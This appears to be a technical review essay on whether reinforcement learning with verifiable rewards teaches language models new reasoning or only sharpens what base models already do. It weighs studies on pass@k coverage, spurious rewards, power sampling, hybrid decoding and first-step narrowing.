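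The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared GRPO and PPO with four others, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has enough problems with both correct and incorrect answers. On the held-out problems, pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1% and pass@256 from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 of 69.1%, and on MATH-500 all six exceeded the base model. These results are more favorable to RLVR than the paper's summary that base models do better at large k on every benchmark.

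Yue and colleagues also subtract each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256, which they treat as an upper bound. Based on the scores in their table, the gap was between 41 and 45 points on the held-out problems. The gap is a useful measure of how much single-attempt accuracy could still improve, but the base model's pass@256 is not a true upper bound, since some of the trained models exceeded it.

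Changing the training settings did not remove the crossover either. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, although that run stopped after 220 steps, before converging. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, even though a penalty for moving away from the base model would be expected to help coverage. With β this small, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly limits how far training can go. This explains why the penalty might not help coverage, but it does not explain the drop in pass@128.

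A trained model's responses may also be too alike simply because its entropy is lower at the same temperature. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, to 0.9 on AMC 2023, until its entropy matched the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Raising the temperature spreads probability over all tokens, including bad ones, so it can't selectively restore the correct solutions that training made rare.

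### Whether the base model already had the solutions

The average curves don't show whether the two models solve the same problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one other. Both sets are small, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

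Two models can also solve the same problem in different ways. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean it gave the tokens lower probabilities on average. The comparison used 16 responses from each model for two AIME problems. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities similar to the lowest among the base model's own responses, so by this measure they resembled its more typical output.

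Yue and colleagues conclude from this that all the reasoning paths of the trained model were already in the base model. A sample of two problems is very small for that claim, and an average over tokens can hide a very unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity of the whole response by only 1.4%, so the response would look typical even though the base model would almost never write it. The coverage results are better evidence, but they show only that the base model can reach a correct answer by some reasoning path.

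### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

A correct answer found that way may be a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. If base models guess more than RL-trained models do, part of their lead at large k comes from the variety of their guesses.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked solutions by hand for problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, where luck would matter most. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally guess the answer without reasoning. The curves on the other 18 looked much as before. Among the hardest of these, the base model produced a sound solution to 5 of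 6 problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model to 4 of 6.

Such judgements depend on the reader's standards. Yue and colleagues print two base-model responses as examples of correct reasoning. One calculates how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. It adds the four ownership totals and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. A lenient reader might accept the solution because the method is correct, but a strict one would reject it because of the arithmetic.

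Programming tasks are a better check, because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the curves crossed on these tasks too.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to exclude correct answers reached by luck in mathematics by using a stricter metric. The metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both its chain of thought (the reasoning before the answer) and its answer are correct. The estimator is otherwise the same as for pass@k. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each one several times. The paper reports results under three rules, which accept a solution if any, most or all of the verdicts are favourable.

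Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with the trained model DAPO-32B. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found sound solutions, possibly from memory. The trained model had no advantage on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with DAPO's training problems, which all had whole-number answers, while Minerva contains physics questions and free-form answers.

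Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's responses reason soundly, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The success rate is then 26%. In a large GRPO group, sound responses get an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. But nearly a third of the correct answers come from flawed reasoning, and each of those responses gets +1.69, the same as a sound response with the right answer. This fits what they saw when they repeated DAPO's training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

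The gap on AIME depends heavily on the judge, which Wen and colleagues name as a key limitation. The judge could inflate the base model's score in large samples by occasionally passing flawed solutions, or lower it by rejecting sound but short solutions as incomplete. The second error is a real possibility here, since Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B's responses to maths problems averaged about 1,400 tokens and DAPO-32B's about 5,000. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts on difficult problems by hand and found them reliable.

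The hand checks and the automated judge support different conclusions about AIME 2024, but they covered base models of different sizes, and the hand checks covered only a handful of problems. Luck probably explains some of the base models' lead in mathematics, but Wen and colleagues tested only one pair of released models, and their explanation doesn't account for the crossing curves in programming. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 extends the claim to programming. Even a lasting gap in CoT-Pass@K would not show how the trained model gained its advantage, because RLVR could have raised the probability of sound solutions that the base model produced less than once in 1,024 attempts.

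### Counting gains and losses problem by problem

Wu and colleagues sorted benchmark problems into four groups: those solved by both models, by only the trained model (a gain), by only the starting model (a loss), and by neither. They allowed most models 8,192 attempts at each math problem, and models with 14 billion parameters 4,096. On the other benchmarks, which covered programming, science, logic and factual questions, the limits were 2,048 for most models and 1,024 for the 14-billion-parameter ones.

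| Trained model | Starting model | Both | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Phi-4-reasoning | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
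| OLMo-2-1B, maths only | Its DPO-trained version | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL-1.5B-v2 is the most interesting case because its developers designed its long training run to expand what the model can solve. Wu and colleagues measure retention, the share of problems solved by the starting model that the trained model still solves, and discovery, the share of problems solved by the trained model that the starting model did not solve. ProRL's retention was 93% and its discovery was 2%. The trained model lost more than three times as many problems as it gained, but both numbers were small compared with the 2,388 problems that both models solved.

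Chance should move problems between groups equally often in both directions, so an imbalance of 48 to 175 is too large to be chance. But for Phi-4 and OLMo, the difference between gains and losses is small enough to be chance. A model may also still be able to solve a "lost" problem, since it could have a small probability of success and still fail 8,192 times.

Nearly all the starting models had already learned from stronger models, in most cases DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RLVR. These counts therefore measure the effect of further RLVR on models that had already acquired many good solutions from a teacher, and so had fewer left to discover and more to lose. OLMo-2-1B, which started from a preference-tuned model, had a discovery rate of 10%, far above the others. But Wu and colleagues gave it only 256 attempts per problem, and with fewer attempts, problems more often switch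 between unsolved and solved by chance.

Comparing models at equal numbers of attempts can also be misleading when their responses differ in length. On five maths benchmarks, ProRL's starting model averaged about 10,400 tokens per response and an earlier version of ProRL about 6,500, so the starting model used about 60% more computation for the same number of attempts. DAPO-32B, by contrast, produced longer responses than its starting model. Nobody in this debate has yet compared coverage at equal numbers of tokens across a similar range of models.

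In a separate run, Wu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DAPO and tested it on OlympiadBench with 256 attempts per problem. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61, so at least some of the early gains were temporary. By then, pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

Answer entropy fell in all five pairs of models that Wu and colleagues compared, while token entropy rose in two, ProRL and DAPO-32B, and fell in the other three. In DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Accuracy rose in every pair, so much of the drop in answer entropy probably reflects fewer wrong answers. Token entropy is an even poorer guide to coverage, because two responses can differ in almost every sentence and still make the same mistake.

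Wu and colleagues also give a proof that RLVR can't make a correct response detectable if it was too rare to detect before training. The proof assumes that rewarding other responses doesn't help a rare one, although all responses share the model's parameters. Under this assumption, penalties on wrong tokens can multiply the rare response's probability by at most exp(2ηTK), where η is the learning rate, T the length of the response and K the number of updates. With 10,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and a learning rate of one in a million, this limit is e²⁰, or nearly half a billion. The proof treats this factor as negligible by letting the detection threshold shrink to zero. With a fixed threshold such as one in 2,700, the bound rules out almost nothing. The 48 problems that ProRL gained are also evidence against the conclusion.

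### Learning from another model's solutions

Distillation affected coverage differently from RLVR. Yue and colleagues compared the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with its RLVR-trained version, Oat-Zero, and with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's for every k.

The distilled model's larger coverage shows that the base model's coverage did not limit what a network of that size could learn. But the comparison with RLVR is uneven, because distillation supplied correct solutions from a much stronger model, while RLVR only indicated whether the model's own attempts were correct. The larger coverage may come from that extra information, the amount of training, or differences in the problems.

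Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions and with DAPO, using the same optimisation settings. Across six maths benchmarks with 256 attempts per problem, fine-tuning gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. With one attempt per problem, DAPO usually did as well or better, for example scoring 85.0% against 78.2% on MATH-500.

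Wu and colleagues conclude that the training objective itself causes the shrinkage. The experiment rules out the choice of problems as the explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, since written solutions also contain steps the model might never have tried. The exact optimum under a KL penalty also shows that rewarding correct answers needn't by itself lower coverage on training problems.

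### Base models as agents

Most of this evidence concerns mathematics and code, which are plentiful in pretraining data. Base models have seen far fewer examples of agentic tasks, where a model must call software tools and respond to the results over several turns. If post-training teaches new abilities anywhere, it might be there. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with 3 to 35 billion parameters. Each model had 128 attempts at every task in three benchmarks: WebShop, where the model must buy a product that matches an instruction, and the tool-use tests BFCL and ACEBench. The checkers examine the state the model's actions produce, so a lucky final answer isn't enough to pass.

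Oh and colleagues had to run base models in a harness, a program that describes the available tools in plain text, turns the model's replies into tool calls, and stops the model before it generates the tool's response itself. The harness contained no solved examples.

With this harness, base models often overtook their post-trained versions. The largest highlighted difference was on WebShop, where Gemma-4-31B solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts before post-training and 56.0% after it. But post-training raised the share of tasks solved on all 128 attempts from zero to 26%. The coverage curves for this pair crossed after about three attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, they had not crossed by 128.

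To summarise a whole curve in one number, Oh and colleagues define scalability for a budget of K attempts:

S(K) = [sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of (pass@K − pass@k)] / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)]

The sum equals the average number of failed attempts before a first success, counting zero for tasks the model never solves within the allowed attempts. Scalability is therefore high when a model often fails at first but succeeds later. The "sharpening tax" is the base model's scalability minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts, this tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

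However, a positive tax doesn't necessarily mean lower coverage. Suppose a base model solves each task on 10% of attempts and the trained model on 90%. Both have a pass@128 of nearly 100%, and the trained model is better for all practical purposes, yet the tax is about 0.07. The count of 36 in 42 shows that post-trained models usually gain less from retries, partly because they need fewer of them. The crossing curves are more direct evidence of lost coverage.

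It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from RLVR. Oh and colleagues call all of their post-trained models "RL post-trained" for convenience, but the 42 comparisons measure the combined effect of every post-training stage. The developers have not fully disclosed how they trained these models, and the training may have included supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In Olmo 3, where the stages are known, supervised fine-tuning removed far more diversity than RLVR did.

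The harness further complicates the comparison because only the base models received it in the main results. Oh and colleagues also tested eight pairs of models, with 32 attempts, under other arrangements. On WebShop, the base version of Gemma-4-31B still outscored the post-trained version, 78.4% to 54.4%, when both used the harness. Without it, the base version scored lower, 38.8% to 52.0%. Withholding the harness from the post-trained models was reasonable, since it lowered their average scores on all three benchmarks. But six of the eight base models solved nothing on BFCL without it. The results therefore show what a base model can do when the harness handles the tool format, which post-training normally has to teach.

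Even with the harness, the base models' advantage depended on making many attempts. At 32 attempts, the base models averaged 49% coverage on BFCL, compared with 62% for the post-trained models. The averages were 49% and 52% on WebShop, and 88% and 87% on ACEBench.

Finally, Oh and colleagues switched off thinking mode, in which many post-trained models write out long reasoning before they act. They did this to compare model families fairly and to avoid giving one side more computation per attempt. But long reasoning is probably the behaviour that RLVR trains most directly, so turning off thinking mode may have removed much of RLVR's benefit. In a test of two large models on BFCL, thinking mode raised the post-trained versions' accuracy and coverage, although the base versions still caught up with enough attempts. The test did not include WebShop, where the gap was largest.

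### Adjusting the temperature during training

Oh and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on a known starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which avoids the problem of undisclosed recipes. They used two small games. In Sokoban, the model pushes a box onto a target, and in FrozenLake, it crosses slippery ice. They trained with PPO and GRPO for 200 steps, then tested each model on 64 new tasks with 128 attempts per task.

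One study compared ordinary sampling with posterior-tempered group sampling (PTGS), which uses a higher temperature for tasks the model usually fails and a lower one for tasks it usually solves. For each task, PTGS keeps running counts of successes and failures, with older results counting for less. It uses these counts to form a Beta distribution over the current success rate, draws a success rate from that distribution, and converts it into a temperature for the next group of rollouts. With a target success rate of 50% and a maximum temperature of 1.5, a drawn value of 0 gives a temperature of 1.5, a value of 0.5 gives 1.0, and a value of 1 gives 0.67. The random draw keeps the method from committing too early to a poor estimate. If the higher temperature produces an occasional success on a hard task, the group has mixed results, which GRPO can use to update the model.

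The table gives averages over five runs, in per cent.

| Method | Sokoban, pass@1 | Sokoban, pass@128 | FrozenLake, pass@1 | FrozenLake, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| PPO with PTGS | 61.1 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| GRPO with PTGS | 39.1 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 81.2 |

Ordinary training lowered coverage by 11 to 22 points, so the trade-off in agentic tasks doesn't depend on hidden training stages or on a harness used on only one side of the comparison. PTGS improved both measures in every case, but coverage remained 4 to 9 points below the starting model's. Some FrozenLake successes are luck, because each move has a 20% chance of slipping sideways and a poor plan can work if the model tries it often enough. The GRPO results use each run's checkpoint with the highest validation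 success, because performance sometimes collapsed later in training.

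## Which parts of a response training changes

Coverage counts show whether a model solves a problem, but not what training changed in its responses. To investigate this, researchers can keep the base model's parameters fixed and try to reproduce the gain by changing only how they sample text. If RLVR only sharpens the output distribution, sharpening the base model's distribution directly should work about as well. Success would show that the gain needed no information beyond the probabilities the base model already assigns, though RLVR might still achieve it differently. Failure would be harder to interpret because the sampling method could be the cause.

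### Sharpening the base model without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drew responses from a power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power α and rescales the results:

π_α(y) ∝ π(y)^α

With α = 4, the value used in the paper, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method uses no verifier, so it helps only if more probable responses are also more often correct.

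Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time. Suppose a response can begin in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and allows one continuation. Opening B has a probability of 60% and allows three continuations, so each complete response that starts with B has a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1/4, the openings are weighted by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, and B is sampled 84% of the time. The power distribution applies the exponent to complete responses, so the weights are 0.4⁴ and 3 × 0.2⁴, and A is sampled 84% of the time. It therefore favours openings that lead to a few very probable responses. Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where a plausible token can lead to a set of weak continuations.

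Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm starts with a draft, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is under π_α, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step is to produce each version from the other. They built responses in blocks of 192 tokens with ten rewrites per block, which took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler with similar accuracy that is 7 to 40 times faster.

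The table shows the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent. HumanEval contains programming tasks, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. The GRPO model was trained only on mathematics.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

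On MATH-500, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, but lowering the temperature alone achieved 67%. Power sampling also beat GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model's pass@k at large k, so sharpening does not necessarily reduce coverage. But the sampler only approximates its target distribution and may keep more variety than exact sampling would.

Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval, was with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. This lead is better evidence of a weak baseline than of power sampling's strength, because GRPO barely improved that model on MATH-500 and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

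### Gains from random rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO and rewarded responses at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 points when they rewarded wrong ones. The Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with spurious rewards, and the effect largely vanished on AIME 2025, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes in a review of the debate.

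A random reward doesn't depend on the response, so advantages average to zero and the expected update should be zero too. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from training with random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 in one update, whereas a token with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Clipping could therefore amplify habits the model already has, such as writing code as part of its reasoning.

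Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems during pretraining. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Rewarding correct answers produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

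This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't prove that contamination caused the whole effect. Random arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in ways other than novelty, so a reasoning habit that helps on MATH-500 might not help with long calculations.

Later results also complicate both explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on the clipping effect and concludes that it is too weak to act as a learning signal. The paper finds that clipping lowers entropy, but that lower entropy doesn't by itself raise accuracy. It also reports gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that random rewards helped Llama on only two types of logic task. Llama almost never used code on those tasks before or after training, so a shift towards code can't explain its gains.

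*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers that seem to switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it treated every question Qwen got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it set out to show.

Much of RLVR's gain may make up for a poor starting prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored far better without its official chat template, and that RLVR mostly brought it up to the level it already reached without the template. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%. Shao and colleagues reported in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that even an irrelevant prompt gave a 19.4% improvement over the default.

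*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the cause, a 20-point gain for this model on this benchmark is weak evidence that a method taught it anything. The same caution applies to power sampling, whose best-known result used the same model, with a starting score of 49.6%.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

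A fairer test needs harder problems and a stronger baseline. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base and compared the trained model with the base model on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RLVR raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to reproduce this gain by changing how the base model generated text, keeping the same limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

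Power sampling did not reliably help on AIME. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always taking the most probable token scored 13.3%. On the 2024 problems it scored slightly below ordinary sampling. With the larger Qwen3-8B, it did no better than ordinary sampling in either year.

One practical problem was that power sampling nearly doubled the share of responses with no final answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable responses may produce more of it.

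Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of RLVR's gain on MATH-500 across three base models, far below the 87% that Karan and Du's figures imply. Different baselines explain part of the gap, because Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Karan and Du's result falls from 87% to 61% when measured against low-temperature sampling.

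Zhang, Lu and colleagues then built a hybrid that runs the base model and the trained model at every step. If both models have the same most probable next token, the hybrid samples from the base model. Otherwise, it uses the trained model's most probable token. The two models' most probable tokens differed at about 4% of steps, but the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on AIME (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

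All the hybrid's AIME responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with this word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Like the solution formats in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the word may lead the model to produce a particular kind of text from pretraining. The table compares this intervention with others, using 16 attempts per problem.

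| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | 24.2% | none |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% | 51% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 43.3% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% | 100% |

The 35% is a rough figure. Beginning with "Alright, I" raised the score to 11.6%, which is about 17% of the gain, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. The contribution of later tokens is clearer. With the same opening, the hybrid's later replacements added 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain. Using the base model's first choice at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the particular tokens the trained model preferred.

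Simple rules could not reproduce the trained model's word choices. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at likely positions cut its accuracy to 4.5%. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary content words, and less than 3% were opening or reflective words.

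### Why a few tokens can matter

RLVR can change a model's responses substantially even if 96% of the tokens can come from the base model, because each token taken from the trained model changes the text that the base model continues. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The base model would seldom have produced such responses by itself.

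Small changes at important steps can also greatly affect the result. If a solution requires 20 correct decisions and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the problem 12% of the time. At 98%, it solves the problem 67% of the time.

A hybrid response of 6,217 tokens contains about 250 tokens borrowed from the trained model. If the base model would have picked each of them 30% of the time, its chance of picking all 250 would be about one in 10¹³¹. Many of the replacements are paraphrases, so the base model might still reach an equivalent solution much more often. The number of changed tokens therefore can't show whether the base model could realistically have reached the solution without further training.

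Sparse changes don't distinguish RLVR from pure sharpening either. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution, which only sharpens the base model, also differs from it mainly at a small number of uncertain tokens. The hybrid also relies on the trained model more than the 4% suggests, because it must run that model at every step to find where the base and trained models disagree.

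The hybrid shows that it is possible to get RLVR's better choices without all of its loss of variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only its lead over the trained model is statistically significant. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried using the trained model for 92% of whole responses and the base model for the rest. This matched the hybrid's single-attempt accuracy but solved only 61.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, so combining the models within each response worked better than using one model per response. Each method had the same number of attempts, but the hybrid needs more computation per attempt.

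### Narrowing at the first step

The importance of openings suggests that a trained model may still be able to complete solutions it no longer starts. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the player can write 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every correct expression, so Zhou and Li could measure solution coverage, the share of a problem's distinct solutions that a model finds in 320 attempts.

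They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also examined public checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with GRPO.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Solution coverage fell by two thirds between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, but still ended slightly above the base model's. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format, so early training made many solutions usable before later training narrowed the range. Coverage fell even on the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, from 56.4% to 28.6%.

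Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The probability of finding a solution in one group is then

P(solve through this group) = P(start in this group) × P(finish correctly, given that start)

Between PPO steps 25 and 275, each token up to the first operation in correct solutions became about 90 times less probable on average, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less probable. The largest drop came at the first number, so the change went beyond the wording of the introduction.

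When given a first step, such as "Let me try: 4 *", the model at step 275 finished with a correct solution from the chosen group 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without one. Some improvement was inevitable, because the hint settles one of the few choices in a short puzzle, but 21.2% is three times the 7% reference rate for completing the expression by chance. With the same first steps, the model also succeeded 10.7 percentage points more often at step 275 than at step 50. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions, though much less likely to start them.

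The clearest cases were 28 groups of solutions that the model had found at training step 50 but never in 320 attempts at training step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied the first step of a solution, the later model completed 52.9% of attempts, about the same as the 47.5% at training step 50. Wei and colleagues similarly found that forcing a step-by-step opening brought back some of the maths solutions that instruction training had suppressed.

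The loss was hard to reverse even when its location was known. In tests on 100 problems with 64 attempts each, asking the model for a different method raised solution coverage only from 11.1% to 12.5%, and a higher temperature raised it to 12.7% while slightly lowering accuracy. Blending the parameters of layers 20 to 28 with their values from step 50 raised coverage to 15.2%, a relative gain of 37%, without lowering accuracy. Dividing the attempts between the two checkpoints raised coverage to 21.1% but cut single-attempt accuracy from 27.8% to 16.1%. Both results were well below the 33.7% measured at step 50, though that figure came from more attempts on a larger set of problems.

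Real math problems leave more room for error after the first step. Zhou and Li gave an RLVR-trained model first calculations that only its base model had used. The trained model finished correctly 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500. These results suggest that it could still use many of the abandoned approaches in longer solutions too.

The narrowing also depended on how developers trained the model. Across six maths benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% after RLVR in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by about 4% between the supervised and final versions of Olmo 3. On Countdown, a supervised model had a solution coverage of 70.9% and a single-attempt accuracy of 33.3%, while the late GRPO checkpoint had a coverage of 26.8% and an accuracy of 42.9%. The coverage comparison favours the supervised model, because it was trained on lists of several correct solutions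 per puzzle.

### A few recurring patterns

Researchers can look for repeated fragments in responses to ordinary maths problems, where nobody can list every solution. For *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and DAPO for 200 steps. They sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training problems and found that wording, logical relations and meaning became less varied. They then counted three-token sequences that appeared in at least half of the responses to a problem. The number of such sequences containing symbolic reasoning, such as equations and function definitions, rose more than fivefold between steps 50 and 200 on training problems, and about fourfold on unseen ones.

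Zhang, Yue and colleagues grouped fragments of the responses and found four or fewer clusters for 67% of training problems and 55% of unseen problems. Some of this convergence should come from higher accuracy, because correct solutions to the same problem often need the same equations. But convergence was more common on training problems, which suggests that repeated practice also matters.

This difference is large enough to help identify a model's training data. One detector samples several responses to a problem and checks how similar the closest ones are. Its average AUC across eight models was 0.70, which means that when a training problem was compared with an unseen one, the training problem got the more suspicious score 70% of the time. For the four publicly released models, however, many of the unseen problems came from difficult competitions, so the detector may have partly measured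 difficulty.

### Changes inside the model

RLVR could change a model's internal computations even when its responses stay similar. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for such changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They trained one autoencoder on activity from the starting model and all its RLVR checkpoints, so that each feature had the same definition throughout training.

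Most of the change was in about ten features near the model's output. The features that became stronger responded mainly to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Adding those features to the starting model's activity raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% that RLVR achieved. Under a lenient check that ignored formatting, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, and the margins of error overlapped widely. The paper's summary says that this intervention recovers about 80% of RLVR's gain, but most of that gain came from putting answers in the required format.

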